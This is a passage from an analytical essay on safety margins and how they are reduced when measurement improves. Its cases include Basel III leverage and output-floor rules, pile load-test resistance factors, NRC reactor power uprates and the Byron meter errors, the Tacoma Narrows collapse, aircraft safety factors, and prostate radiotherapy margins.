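De Gregorio therefore expected that if regulators had limited leverage, leverage would have predicted failure poorly and the risk-weighted ratio would have predicted it better. The results for small American banks are consistent with this but not conclusive, because those banks also had to meet a risk-weighted minimum. By his argument, the risk-weighted ratio should therefore have lost some of its predictive power too.

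Earlier evidence is mixed too. Estrella and colleagues, whom Haldane and Madouros cite in support, studied American bank failures around 1990. They found that the two ratios predicted failure within two years equally well, but that the risk-weighted one was better over longer periods.

None of these comparisons tests Basel II directly. Its internal-model rules for loans began to apply only at the end of 2006, and the advanced version a year later, shortly before the crisis. The weighted ratios in Haldane and Madouros's test of global banks therefore came largely from Basel I's five crude weights for loans, together with models for trading. Their result is good evidence that a bank could look safe on the regulated measure and still be weak, but poor evidence that replacing crude weights with precise estimates made banks weaker. The number of failures also depends partly on policy, since some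 banks count as failed only because a government chose to help them.

The German loan data are stronger evidence that some banks using internal models held too little capital, but we can't tell from the data how many of those banks would have failed.

### A minimum that ignores risk weights

Haldane and Madouros wanted regulators to put leverage on an equal footing with risk-weighted capital. Basel III, the set of rules that followed the crisis, introduced an international requirement that banks hold Tier 1 capital of at least 3 percent of their total exposure, which includes their assets and many commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets.

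For the €200,000 mortgage, the 3 percent leverage ratio requires €6,000 of capital, almost twice what the formula requires. A bank that made only such loans would have to hold €6,000 against each one, and reducing its estimated PD from 0.5 to 0.25 percent would not lower that amount.

Basel III requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3 percent of all assets, known as the leverage ratio, and at least 6 percent of risk-weighted assets. The two requirements are equal when a bank's average risk weight is 50 percent, so, leaving aside the additional buffers, the leverage ratio sets the requirement for banks with a lower average. Banks with many mortgages and government bonds are the most likely to be in this group.

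The Basel Committee had considered a simple ratio of this kind in 1988 but preferred risk weights. It thought weights allowed fairer comparisons between countries and made it easier to include off-balance-sheet commitments. It also thought a simple ratio would discourage banks from holding safe assets, which is still the main objection. If €100 of government bonds and €100 of risky loans both need €3 of capital, the loans earn more for the same capital, so a bank subject only to a leverage ratio has a motive to replace the bonds with loans.

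Using both ratios limits each kind of avoidance, since a bank has to satisfy whichever is stricter. De Gregorio considered this wise but warned that risk could still move to places that neither ratio covers. He would rely on a few simple limits, supplemented by complicated rules. He noted that Chile limited leverage, gave mortgages a higher risk weight and did not accept internal models for credit risk.

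The minimum leverage requirement is now law in all the main jurisdictions, in different forms. The EU has applied the 3 percent requirement since 2021. The UK sets 3.25 percent for its largest banks but leaves out their deposits at central banks. American banks have faced a leverage requirement for decades, and the largest have to meet an additional one. In late 2025 the American agencies reduced the extra amount for the very largest banks, partly because it discouraged them from holding and trading government bonds, the objection the Basel Committee had raised in 1988.

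### A limit on what models can save

Basel II temporarily limited how far a bank's capital requirement could fall below its old requirement under the 1988 accord. A bank that had needed €10 billion could not go below €9.5 billion in the first year, €9 billion in the second or €8 billion in the third. The advanced approaches started in the second year. A bank whose models produced a 26 percent reduction, like the median American bank in the impact study, could have cut its capital by no more than 20 percent in the third year. The limit was based on the assumption that supervisors would trust the models more as they gained experience.

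In December 2017, the Committee published revisions that made the limit permanent under the name "output floor". A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its internal models and once with the regulators' standard weights. The total it uses may not be lower than 72.5 percent of the standard figure.

Suppose a bank has €2 billion of mortgages like the one above, and their standard weight is Basel II's 35 percent. (The current standard weight depends on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.) A second bank has the same mortgages and €1 billion of company loans with a PD of 1 percent and an LGD of 45 percent. The Committee's formula gives the company loans a weight of 92.32 percent, compared with a standard weight of 100 percent.

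| | Standard weights | Internal models | 72.5% of standard | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages only | €700 million | €390 million | €508 million | €508 million |
| Mortgages and company loans | €1,700 million | €1,313 million | €1,233 million | €1,313 million |

At 8 percent, the first bank needs €40.6 million of capital instead of the €31.2 million calculated from its models. The floor has no effect on the second bank, although its mortgages and its estimates for them are the same. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, the company loans make up for the low weights on the mortgages. The second bank could lower its estimates by another 6 percent before the floor took effect.

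The floor therefore limits how far a bank's estimates together can reduce its capital, whether or not those estimates are right. Once a bank has reached the floor, lower risk estimates no longer reduce its required capital, whether they come from under-reporting or from better measurement. The floor is also only as reliable as the standard weights. If a 35 percent weight is too low for mortgages in a housing crash, a floor based on 72.5 percent of that weight is even less adequate.

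The EU began to phase in the floor in January 2025. Its regulation sets the level at 55 percent in 2026, rising to 72.5 percent in 2030. Until the end of 2032, member states may let banks use reduced weights for low-loss mortgages when they calculate the floor. This weakens the floor for a type of loan where models had produced some of the largest savings. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority set the start for January 2027 and the full 72.5 percent for 2030.

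The United States has a stricter rule. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a large bank that uses internal models must also calculate its requirement under the general rules for other banks and meet the higher of the two. This is in effect a floor of 100 percent, so models can raise an American bank's risk-weighted requirement but can't reduce it below the standard one. In 2023 the American agencies proposed dropping internal models for credit risk altogether. The industry strongly opposed this, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the plan.

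### An allowance for poor data

European rules also require a bank that uses its own models to add a "margin of conservatism" to its best estimate of risk, with a larger margin where its data or methods are weaker. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes detailed banking standards, divide the sources of error into three categories: faults in data and methods, changes in lending standards or market conditions that make old data less relevant, and the general error of estimating from a limited sample.

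Suppose a bank's best estimate of the probability of default (PD) on the €200,000 mortgage is 0.40 percent. The bank adds 0.25 percentage points because it lost some of its default records after a merger, and another 0.10 points for general estimation error. The resulting PD of 0.75 percent gives a risk weight of 25.81 percent and required capital of about €4,130. If the bank then recovers the records and they leave its best estimate unchanged, it can remove the 0.25 points. This lowers the PD to 0.50 percent and cuts required capital by about a quarter, to €3,118.

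The recovered records might also contain more defaults than the bank expected. If the best estimate rose to 0.65 percent, the final PD would still be 0.75 percent and the bank would save nothing. The allowance disappears in both cases, but in the second the rise in the best estimate offsets its removal.

Of all the margins in the banking rules, this one comes closest to shrinking only when uncertainty does. The bank has to name the deficiency, estimate its effect and correct it before it can remove the allowance, and the part for general estimation error remains even then. Without such a system, a few banks in the American study had quietly chosen cautious figures because they lacked data. The agencies knew that correcting those figures would reduce required capital but couldn't say by how much.

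But a bank can add an allowance only for faults that somebody has noticed. In the example, none of the 0.35 points covers a housing crash unlike any in the records, or a change in the law that makes it harder to repossess homes. Protection against those has to come from the 1-in-1,000 standard, the leverage ratio and the output floor. The bank also has an incentive to understate how serious each deficiency is, because it makes the first estimate itself and a smaller figure reduces the capital it must hold.

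The requirement remains in force in the EU, and the UK kept it after leaving. It has less effect where a floor sets the bank's capital. For a bank that makes only mortgages like this one, the full output floor would require €4,060 per loan. Fixing the data would then save the bank €70 per loan, instead of the €1,012 it would save under its own model.

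## Engineering codes that trade tests for smaller safety factors

A European bank that repairs its loan records may drop part of its allowance for poor data. Engineers have made similar trades for decades. A designer who pays for a better test or instrument may use a smaller safety factor. The outcomes are clearer in engineering than in banking.

### Fewer piles after a load test

Where the surface soil is too soft to hold a bridge, builders drive steel or concrete piles down to firmer layers. A pile's strength depends largely on soil that engineers know only from a few boreholes. The bridge code of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) therefore requires designers to multiply the estimated strength by a resistance factor below 1, which is higher when the strength is checked by a better method. TxDOT's *Resistance Factors*, the Texas transport department's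 instructions, refers designers to AASHTO's table and notes that load tests and dynamic tests can allow a higher factor than hammer equations alone.

A hammer equation estimates a pile's strength from how far it sinks with each hammer blow. In a dynamic test, gauges on the pile record the force of a blow and the pile's movement. In a static load test, engineers press down on a finished pile with a known force and measure how far it sinks.

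Suppose a foundation must carry a design load of 40,000 kilonewtons, including the code's allowance for heavy traffic, and each pile has an estimated strength of 2,000 kilonewtons.

| Check on the pile's strength | Resistance factor | Usable strength per pile (kilonewtons) | Piles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates formula, a hammer equation | 0.40 | 800 | 50 |
| Computer simulation of the driving, with the hammer checked on site | 0.50 | 1,000 | 40 |
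| Dynamic tests on at least two piles and 2% of the total | 0.65 | 1,300 | 31 |
| One static load test, or dynamic tests on every pile | 0.75 | 1,500 | 27 |
| One static load test plus dynamic tests on at least two piles and 2% of the total | 0.80 | 1,600 | 25 |

The fullest testing saves 15 of the 40 piles needed with a simulation alone. Where the ground varies across the site, the code requires separate tests for each type of ground. Older American rules also allowed smaller margins with more testing, using a single safety factor that fell from 3.5 with the least testing to 1.9 with the most.

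The saving depends on the tests confirming the estimate. If each pile holds only 1,500 kilonewtons in the tests, the foundation needs 34 piles. Below 1,250 kilonewtons, it needs more piles than it would have without testing. A test can therefore lower the central estimate enough to cancel the saving from the smaller margin.

Eurocode 7, the European code for foundations, also rewards the number of tests. The designer divides the average measured strength by one factor and the lowest measured strength by another, then uses the smaller result:

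characteristic strength = the smaller of (average ÷ ξ₁) and (lowest ÷ ξ₂)

| Static load tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ₁, for the average | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| ξ₂, for the lowest | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single test result of 2,000 kilonewtons gives a characteristic strength of 1,429 kilonewtons. Three tests with an average of 2,000 and a lowest value of 1,800 give 1,667, and five tests with the same average and lowest value give 1,800. Leaving out the code's other factors, the same foundation would need 28, 24 and 23 piles respectively. With five tests, the code no longer makes an allowance for having few tests, and the designer uses the strength of the weakest pile tested. The separate partial factors for load and strength still apply, however many tests the builder pays for.

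Countries may replace these recommended values with their own, as the Danish Authority of Social Services and Housing's *DS EN 1997-1 DK NA 2021* (2021) shows. German researchers calibrated factors to their country's previous safety level because the recommended ones would usually have required stronger and costlier foundations than before. The size of the margin therefore reflects past practice as well as measured scatter.

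A code can also set the same resistance factor regardless of testing. Caltrans, California's transport department, used a factor of 0.7 for every type of foundation, design method and direction of load. Under that rule, the example would need 29 piles whatever tests the designer chose. Designers then have no reason to pay for better evidence, a complaint Finkel also made about cancer rules.

The case for allowing smaller safety factors in exchange for tests is strong because a static load test measures almost exactly what the engineer needs to know. The test can reveal a weak layer of soil, poor concrete or a wrong theory, because in each case the pile sinks under less load than predicted. Even a weakness the engineer never thought of lowers the measured strength.

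A test on one pile represents its neighbours only if they stand in similar ground, and a test that lasts hours or days reveals little about settlement over decades. It also doesn't cover scour, the loss of soil around a foundation when a river floods. In a 2003 analysis of 503 American bridge failures, Wardhana and Hadipriono attributed about half to floods and scour. Designers must discount the soil that they expect a severe flood to remove, but a flood may remove more. If that weakens each pile in the example by a fifth, 40 piles can still carry 64,000 kilonewtons, while 25 piles can carry exactly the design load of 40,000.

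Foundations rarely fail under load, so failure counts can't show whether tested foundations with fewer piles fail more often. The code still keeps one separate allowance for unexpected weakness. Designers must cut the resistance factor by a fifth for groups of fewer than five piles, because few other piles can take the load if one is weak.

### Reactors that run closer to their limit

An American reactor's licence limits the heat its core may produce. Its operator must show that the emergency cooling system would cope if a large pipe burst. From 1974, the standard analysis had to assume that the reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power when the accident began.

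Operators calculate power from a heat balance. They essentially multiply the flow of feedwater, which the plant turns into steam, by the heat each kilogram gains, so a 1 percent error in the flow causes roughly a 1 percent error in the power. Most plants measured the flow with a venturi, a narrow section of pipe where the pressure drops as the water speeds up. In the late 1990s, some operators proposed using more accurate ultrasonic meters.

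The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let operators assume less than 102 percent of a reactor's licensed power in accident analyses, though never less than 100 percent, if they could show that their measurements justified it. For example, the operator of a reactor licensed for 3,000 megawatts of heat might assume 3,060 in its analysis. If a new meter cuts the error in measured power to 0.5 percent, the operator can apply to run at about 3,045 megawatts, because 3,045 plus 0.5 percent is still about 3,060. The reactor would then produce 1.5 percent more power under the same accident analysis.

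Before the NRC dropped the 2 percent margin, it tried to find out what it was for. The 1974 rule described it as an allowance for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that it covered other uncertainties too. Staff searched the record of the original hearings and found no basis for the number. An earlier draft had mentioned only instrument error, and nobody had recorded why the wording changed. The NRC concluded that the margin had covered measurement error alone. It had asked for comments on what else the margin might cover. The industry body and the meter manufacturer that replied both supported the change, and neither named anything else.

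A mistake about this would have mattered less because other margins remained. Operators using the standard analysis still had to add 20 percent to the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown and to assume the most damaging single failure of the cooling equipment. Experiments since 1974 had also shown that the method overestimated the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. The NRC expected a 1 percent change in power to alter that temperature by about 15°F (8°C), so the whole 2 percent power margin corresponded to about 30°F.

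The NRC did not accept the industry's claim that a smaller chance of exceeding the analysed power makes a plant safer overall. It replied that a plant that uses the change to raise its output may lose some margin, though probably very little. It also refused to let plants with measurement errors above 2 percent rely on the other cautious assumptions to cover the excess.

NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists increases of this kind at 69 reactor units, the first of them through an exemption in 1999. Four more units received one as part of a larger increase. Most gained between 1.4 and 1.7 percent. Peach Bottom 2, in Pennsylvania, received four power increases of various kinds between 1994 and 2017, which together raised its power by about 22 percent. The larger increases needed their own safety analyses, but each also drew on the reserves that had made the measurement margin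 seem unnecessary.

### What the meters missed at Byron and Braidwood

The most serious test of the new instruments came at two Illinois power stations, Byron and Braidwood, which had kept the 2 percent margin. Deposits in a venturi can make it read too high, so operators run the reactor below its limit without knowing it. According to NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), the stations' owner, Exelon, used ultrasonic meters to correct the venturi readings and recover the lost output.

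At Byron, the corrected readings were too low. According to NRC (2005), both reactors ran above their licensed power for periods between May 2000 and August 2003. Unit 1 peaked at 102.62 percent of licensed power and Unit 2 at 101.88 percent. Byron's first report to the NRC, in 2003, had listed Unit 2 as only about 0.6 percent over the limit.

The meter timed how long eddies in the water took to pass between two ultrasonic beams. The manufacturer's bulletins, circulated by King (2006) in *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info*, attribute the fault to noise from nearby plant equipment. While it lasted, the noise could make the eddies seem slower than they were, which biased the flow reading low.

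Other evidence pointed to the problem. Tests before the meters came into use implied that Byron's reactors would produce more electricity than Braidwood's, which had a similar design. Exelon couldn't explain the difference. It waited a year, then began using the meters on the assumption that they were right. After the NRC approved a separate 5 percent increase in 2001, Byron's Unit 1 could not reach the full amount, but a company review in 2002 still concluded that the reactor was within its limit. Engineers identified the problem in 2003, when they put another meter on the pipe that fed all four feedwater lines and found that its reading did not match the sum of the four.

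Exelon could sell more electricity when the reading was low, so it had the same motive as the German banks. The inspectors found that it had missed several chances to recognise the problem but did not accuse it of choosing the convenient reading. An independent comparison exposed the bias, and such comparisons are the remedy suggested earlier for measurers who gain from a low result.

At its peak, Unit 1 exceeded even the 102 percent assumed in the standard accident analysis, by 0.62 percentage points. By the NRC's rule of thumb, that corresponds to about 9°F of cladding temperature. With the same misreading, a plant that had already raised its licensed power by 1.6 percent would have exceeded the analysed power by nearly 2.3 points, or about 34°F. Giving up the margin would have made the excess almost four times as large, but still small compared with a reserve of hundreds of degrees. The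 inspectors rated the actual event as having very low safety significance because it had not damaged the cladding.

Other plants had the same fault as Byron. NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), an internal staff note, counts six plants where this type of meter led to excess power. In early 2004, 30 American units used it, 13 of them to justify a higher licensed power. NRC's *Abnormalities in Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Instrumentation* adds that staff had not seen the problem at plants approved for higher power on that basis. This may be because the NRC had reviewed the error calculations for those plants but not for plants that only recovered lost output, though 13 units are too few to be sure.

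In September 2007, the NRC suspended its approval of the meter for new uses (NRC 2007). One objection was that the manufacturer assumed laboratory calibrations would hold in a working plant. A competing ultrasonic meter passed the same review. Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, had received permission to run at higher power in January 2004. It gave up that permission in May, before using it, after the manufacturer warned about possible errors. Byron and Braidwood received measurement-based power increases of 1.6 percent in 2014.

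### Slender decks and the wind

The pile and reactor rules reduce a stated safety margin in return for a stated improvement. Better theory led designers of suspension bridges to reduce their margins too, but no code stated what they were giving up.

A suspension bridge hangs from cables, and its deck has to be stiff enough that a heavy vehicle doesn't bend it too far. Early designers calculated the stiffness as though the cables kept their shape. Deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published in 1888, allows for the fact that a heavy, tight cable resists being pulled out of shape. If traffic bends the deck into a wave, the resistance to that wave is proportional to:

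EI × k⁴ + H × k²

EI is the stiffness of the deck, H is the tension in the cables, and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. On a bridge twice as long, the waves are twice as long and k is half as large, so the deck's contribution relative to the cables' falls to a quarter. The greater cable tension of a longer bridge reduces it further. Designers correctly concluded that a long bridge needs little deck stiffness to carry traffic.

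| Bridge | Opened | Main span | Depth of deck structure | Depth as a share of span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, New York | 1903 | 1,600 ft | 40 ft | 1/40 |
| Golden Gate, San Francisco | 1937 | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 1/168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone, New York | 1939 | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 1/209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, Washington | 1940 | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 1/350 |

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was also unusually narrow, at 39 feet, or 1/72 of its span, compared with about 1/47 for the Golden Gate. Clark Eldridge, an engineer for the state, had proposed trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, a consultant who had done much to develop the theory in America, replaced them with solid girders 8 feet deep, which made the bridge cheaper.

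On 7 November 1940, four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened, its deck began to twist in a wind of about 42 miles per hour and broke up. The designers had treated wind in their calculations as a steady sideways push. That force grows with the square of the wind speed, so a 42-mile-per-hour wind pushes with only 18 percent of the force of a 100-mile-per-hour one, and the bridge had ample strength to resist it. But as the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around itself, and the air then added energy to each swing. The motion grew once the wind supplied more energy than the structure could absorb.

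Steel that was twice as strong but no stiffer would not have changed the wind speed at which the twisting began, but a deeper or wider deck would have raised it. The old trusses had therefore protected against twisting in a way no one had calculated. Deflection theory gave designers a sound reason to remove the trusses but did not account for this protection. Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff investigated the collapse for the federal government. They found that the bridge could safely resist the steady forces that engineers usually considered, and they blamed its extreme flexibility for the motion.

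The replacement Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1950 with trusses 33 feet deep, or 1/85 of the span. Engineers began to test models of decks in wind tunnels, and in 1966 Britain's Severn Bridge opened with a streamlined deck only about 10 feet deep, or roughly 1/324 of its 3,240-foot span. It was almost as slender as the original Tacoma Narrows Bridge, but its designers had tested for the behaviour that destroyed that bridge. The Severn Bridge later needed strengthening because of heavier traffic and cracked welds, not because the wind twisted it.

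### Whether success wears margins away

In *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), the engineers Sibly and Walker compared the Tacoma Narrows collapse with the failures of the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and a steel box-girder bridge at Milford Haven in 1970. In their account, the failures followed a pattern in which engineers began with a cautious version of a new design and extended it as it succeeded. Eventually an effect that had been too small to matter in the early versions became decisive, and nobody was looking for it.

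Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, developed the argument in *Design Paradigms* and other books. He thought success misleads bridge designers, much as safe returns misled NASA about the shuttle, and that each bridge that stands gives them a reason to trim the next. He also noticed that the five failures were about 30 years apart, roughly the time one generation of engineers takes to replace another, and suggested that another might be due around 2000. He counted London's Millennium Bridge as support. It closed in June 2000, two days after it opened, because it swayed sideways under the crowd.

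The regular interval is weak evidence. Five failures give only four gaps, ranging from 28 to 33 years, and the gaps depend on the choice of failures. The series omits the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio, which collapsed in 1967 because of a crack in one link of its suspension chain, killing 46 people. The Millennium Bridge swayed but did not fall. A fair test would also count the types of bridge that engineers extended for decades without a disaster, which neither Petroski nor Sibly and Walker did.

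The failures also had other causes. Poor castings and workmanship weakened the Tay Bridge, and at Quebec the engineers underestimated the weight of the bridge itself. Light traffic and a tight budget favoured a narrow deck at Tacoma Narrows. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, West Virginia, in 1854, and the historian David Billington argued that designers had forgotten this known danger. Slenderness alone doesn't explain the Tacoma Narrows collapse, since the George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 without a stiffening truss and its great weight and width kept it steady.

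These objections weaken the timetable more than Sibly and Walker's description of the mechanism. But that description is mainly about confidence gained from success, and a designer can become overconfident without measuring anything better. Tacoma Narrows is evidence about measurement because engineers used a more accurate theory to justify the thinner deck. Past success then made it easier to trust the theory beyond the range of bridges on which it had been tried.

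### An aircraft factor that stayed at 1.5

Aircraft designers still use the safety factor of 1.5 that American authorities settled on in the 1930s, although their methods are much better now. The limit load is the highest load they expect in service. Each part must carry that load without lasting damage, and 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing. If an airliner's limit is a manoeuvre at 2.5 times the force of gravity, its structure must survive 3.75 times the force of gravity.

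From the 1940s, specialists in structural reliability, including Alfred Freudenthal, argued that a fixed safety factor was arbitrary and that designers should calculate the chance of failure instead. In the 1960s the US Air Force funded research into such statistical criteria. Designers of spacecraft and rockets also had a practical reason to use lower factors, because every kilogram of structure displaces payload. Factors of 1.4 for crewed American spacecraft and 1.25 for uncrewed rockets are common.

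Reducing the safety factor for airliners from 1.5 to 1.4 would cut the required strength by 6.7 percent, but the weight would fall by less, because fatigue resistance or stiffness determines the thickness of many parts. Designers also can't guarantee that an aircraft will never exceed the limit load, which is the maximum expected in service. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell out of control over the Pacific, and the pilots pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity. The aircraft landed with a damaged tail. It was below its maximum weight, which reduced the load on the wings, but the episode shows why regulators kept a factor above the limit load.

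European rules allow one reduction, for aircraft that use computers to limit the loads on the wings. Designers must consider what happens when such a system fails, and the safety factor they need depends on how likely the failure is. The structure needs a factor of 1.5 at the moment of failure if the chance is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, but only 1.25 if it is 1 in a billion. The factor for normal flight remains fixed.

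### The reserve above the fixed factor

A fixed factor doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of real strength. Suppose a manufacturer aims one standard deviation above the required 1.5 to avoid failing the certification test. If its strength calculations have a standard error of 10 percent, it designs for 1.65. If better analysis cuts the error to 3 percent, it designs for about 1.55. The legal factor is the same, but the average wing is 6 percent weaker. Teichgräber described this same loss of hidden safeties in building codes.

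Some modern tests fit this explanation. A Boeing 777 wing broke at 1.54 times the limit load in 1995. An Airbus A380 wing broke just short of 1.5 in 2006, and Airbus reinforced it. In 2019, the fuselage of a Boeing 777X tore at about 1.48. Results so close to the required 1.5 suggest that designers aimed for it and added little extra strength. The wing of the C-17, a military transport, failed at only 1.28 in 1992, partly because of a computing error and optimistic design assumptions.

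These few well-publicised tests don't show that earlier aircraft were stronger. In the 1950s, Jablecki catalogued American aircraft structures that had failed prematurely in tests during the previous decade, so crude methods could produce weak parts as well as heavy ones. Some later parts also have large reserves of strength. Accident investigators calculated that the tail fin of American Airlines Flight 587, which broke off after take-off in 2001, had withstood about twice its limit load. Better analysis plausibly removed some hidden strength, but these cases can't show how much.

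The fin broke because the first officer moved the rudder rapidly from side to side. The design rules were based on a single rudder movement and did not cover the loads that built up. Better knowledge of the fin's strength would not have revealed this omission, but an even stronger fin might have survived.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had a cabin designed to withstand 2.5 times its working pressure, more than British rules required. Two Comets broke up in 1954 after roughly 900 and 1,300 pressurised flights, because fatigue from repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin through more than 15,000 pressure cycles. But it had first loaded that section to a high pressure, which strengthened the metal around the points where cracks would normally start, so the test greatly overstated how long cabins in service would last.

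### Which dangers the spare margin could meet

The flow measurements at Byron and the calculations for the Tacoma Narrows bridge both omitted something, but only the bridge's omission led to disaster. At Byron, noise in a flow meter raised the reactor's power, a quantity the accident analysis already included. Each cautious assumption about cladding temperature could absorb some of the error, and other instruments could show that the power was wrong. The bridge calculations didn't include twisting in the wind. Spare strength against traffic or a steady wind couldn't offset it, and more accurate figures for either load wouldn't have revealed the danger.

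Piles are similar to the reactor case, because weak soil and heavy traffic both reduce the gap between strength and load, which the test measures. Scour also reduces this gap, but the test can't predict it, so the extra piles left out because of testing would have helped protect against it. Fatigue is more like the wind case. Safety depends on how many more flights a part can survive, and a cabin can easily pass a pressure test when it has few flights left.

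Material chosen for one purpose often serves another. A deeper truss resists twisting as well as bending, and a thicker cabin wall lowers the stress that causes fatigue as well as raising the pressure at which the cabin bursts. A designer who removes material because a better calculation shows that one purpose doesn't require it therefore has to check the others separately. Bridge designers now test decks for wind-driven motion, and aircraft rules set separate requirements for fatigue, but both fields introduced these checks after collapses.

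## Radiotherapy, where patients' outcomes show both results

Doctors who treat cancer with radiation can count the harm from a thinner safety margin, which engineers can seldom do because bridges and aircraft rarely fail. The doctors aim the beam at the tumour plus a margin specified in millimetres, and imaging in the treatment room now lets them aim more precisely. If the margin is too small, part of the tumour gets too little radiation and the cancer may return. If it is too large, the beam damages healthy organs nearby. Hospitals record both outcomes for each patient.

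Much of the evidence comes from prostate cancer. The prostate lies just below the bladder and in front of the rectum, so the margin includes part of both. Even a thin margin contains a lot of tissue. If a 40-millilitre prostate were a sphere, a 10-millimetre margin would add 87 millilitres, a 4-millimetre margin 27 and a 2-millimetre margin 12. Unlike spare steel in a bridge, which costs money, this margin can injure the person it is meant to protect, even when the beam is aimed perfectly.

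### A formula in millimetres

Doctors plan the treatment on a single scan and deliver it over five to about forty sessions. On the scan they outline the target, which is the tumour and any nearby tissue they think may contain cancer. Systematic errors repeat in every session, as happens when the prostate sat unusually far forward during the planning scan. Random errors vary from day to day. *Markerless dynamic tumor tracking (MDTT) radiotherapy using diaphragm as a surrogate* explains that a systematic error shifts the whole dose away from the target, while random errors blur the dose around it.

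In 2000 the Dutch physicist Marcel van Herk and his colleagues published a way to set the margin, which *Target margin design through analyzing a large cohort of clinical log data* gives in its usual form:

margin = 2.5Σ + 0.7σ

Σ is the standard deviation of the systematic errors, and σ is that of the random errors. The aim is to give 90 percent of patients at least 95 percent of the prescribed dose throughout the target. The multiplier is 2.5 because 90 percent of shifts in a three-dimensional normal distribution are shorter than 2.5 standard deviations. Random errors count for less because they partly average out over many sessions.

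Suppose that without daily imaging both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 3 millimetres. The margin is 7.5 plus 2.1, or 9.6 millimetres. For daily imaging, *An Inter-observer Study to Determine Radiotherapy Planning Target Volumes*, which concerns gynaecological cancers, assumes 1 millimetre for each. The margin is then 3.2 millimetres, a third of what it was. (With only five sessions, the random errors average out less. A correction in *Investigating Setup Error Differences between Conventional and Ultra‐Hypofractionated Whole Pelvis Radiation Therapy* raises the figure to about 3.4.)

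The assumed 1 millimetre of systematic error leaves out mistakes in outlining the target. Two doctors rarely draw exactly the same outline, and a wrong outline affects every session, however well the staff position the patient. The table adds an outlining error with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, chosen for illustration.

| | Without daily imaging | With daily imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning errors, systematic and random | 3 mm each | 1 mm each |
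| Margin for positioning errors alone | 9.6 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Margin that also covers the outlining error | 11.1 mm | 6.3 mm |
| Patients who get the intended dose if the margin ignores the outlining error | 77% | 26% |

Ignoring the outlining error does modest damage when positioning is crude, but the damage becomes severe once positioning is precise, as in the general model of measured and unmeasured error. Many of the other 74 percent would miss the intended dose only slightly, and not every underdosed tumour grows back. A hospital can avoid the problem by measuring how much its doctors' outlines differ and including the result in Σ. But the formula also leaves out rotation of the target and changes in its shape, according to *Optimizing cardio‐respiratory motion management in stereotactic arrhythmia radioablation*.

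### More recurrences with narrow margins in Brussels

From the early 2000s, hospitals began implanting small metal markers in the prostate, which show up on an X-ray and let staff line up the beam before each session. This measurement led directly to smaller margins. *Improvement in toxicity in high risk prostate cancer patients* describes a centre that introduced markers in 2005 and substantially reduced its margins at the same time. It also mentions the concern that large reductions could make the beam miss part of the target.

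Results at the university hospital in Brussels seemed to justify that concern. In 2009 Benedikt Engels and his colleagues reported more recurrences among men who were positioned by markers and treated with narrow margins than among men who were positioned by their bones and treated with wider margins. Because the hospital had changed both the positioning method and the margin, its doctors later compared two margins using the same method.

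Engels, Soete and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of planning target volume margins and rectal distention on biochemical failure*, followed 50 men whom staff positioned daily using markers. The first 25 had margins of 3 millimetres to each side, 5 from front to back and 4 from head to foot, and the next 25 had margins of 6 millimetres in every direction. After five years, 74 percent of the first group and 96 percent of the second were free of recurrence, which doctors detect from a rise in PSA, a protein the prostate releases into the blood. That is roughly six or seven recurrences in the first group and one in the second.

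A second result suggests what the narrow margins had failed to cover. Among men whose rectum was distended on the planning scan, 75 percent were free of recurrence after five years, compared with 89 percent of the others. A full rectum pushes the prostate forward and can change its shape. If the rectum is emptier during treatment, the plan is wrong in every session. Markers show staff where the prostate has moved, so they can reposition the patient to match. Repositioning can't correct a change in the prostate's shape or restore the original position of the seminal vesicles, two small glands behind the prostate that cancer can invade.

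Earlier studies had linked a full rectum to recurrence when hospitals did not locate the prostate itself each day. De Crevoisier, Tucker and colleagues examined 127 men in *Increased risk of biochemical and local failure in patients with distended rectum* (2005), and *Increased Risk of Biochemical and Clinical Failure for Prostate Patients* (2007) used data on 549 men from a Dutch trial. The Dutch doctors had used a 10-millimetre margin for most of the dose, so even a wide margin may not fully cover errors in the prostate's position. But *Degree of Rectal Distension Seen on Prostate Radiotherapy Planning CT Scan* (2016) reports no such link among men treated with image guidance. Markers or scans may therefore solve the problem at some hospitals, depending on what the images show and how much margin remains.

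The Brussels comparison is weak evidence about the size of the effect. With 25 men in each group, one fewer recurrence among the men with narrow margins could have made the difference statistically insignificant. The comparison was not randomized, and the second group was treated later, so other improvements in care may have helped them. The figure for margins also was not adjusted for other differences between the men. The department already knew that its narrow margins had gone badly, and if it learned this from the same 25 men with narrow margins, bad luck probably made their results look worse than the margins alone would explain. PSA can also rise because the cancer had spread before treatment, which no margin around the prostate could have prevented.

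### Half the margin with MRI

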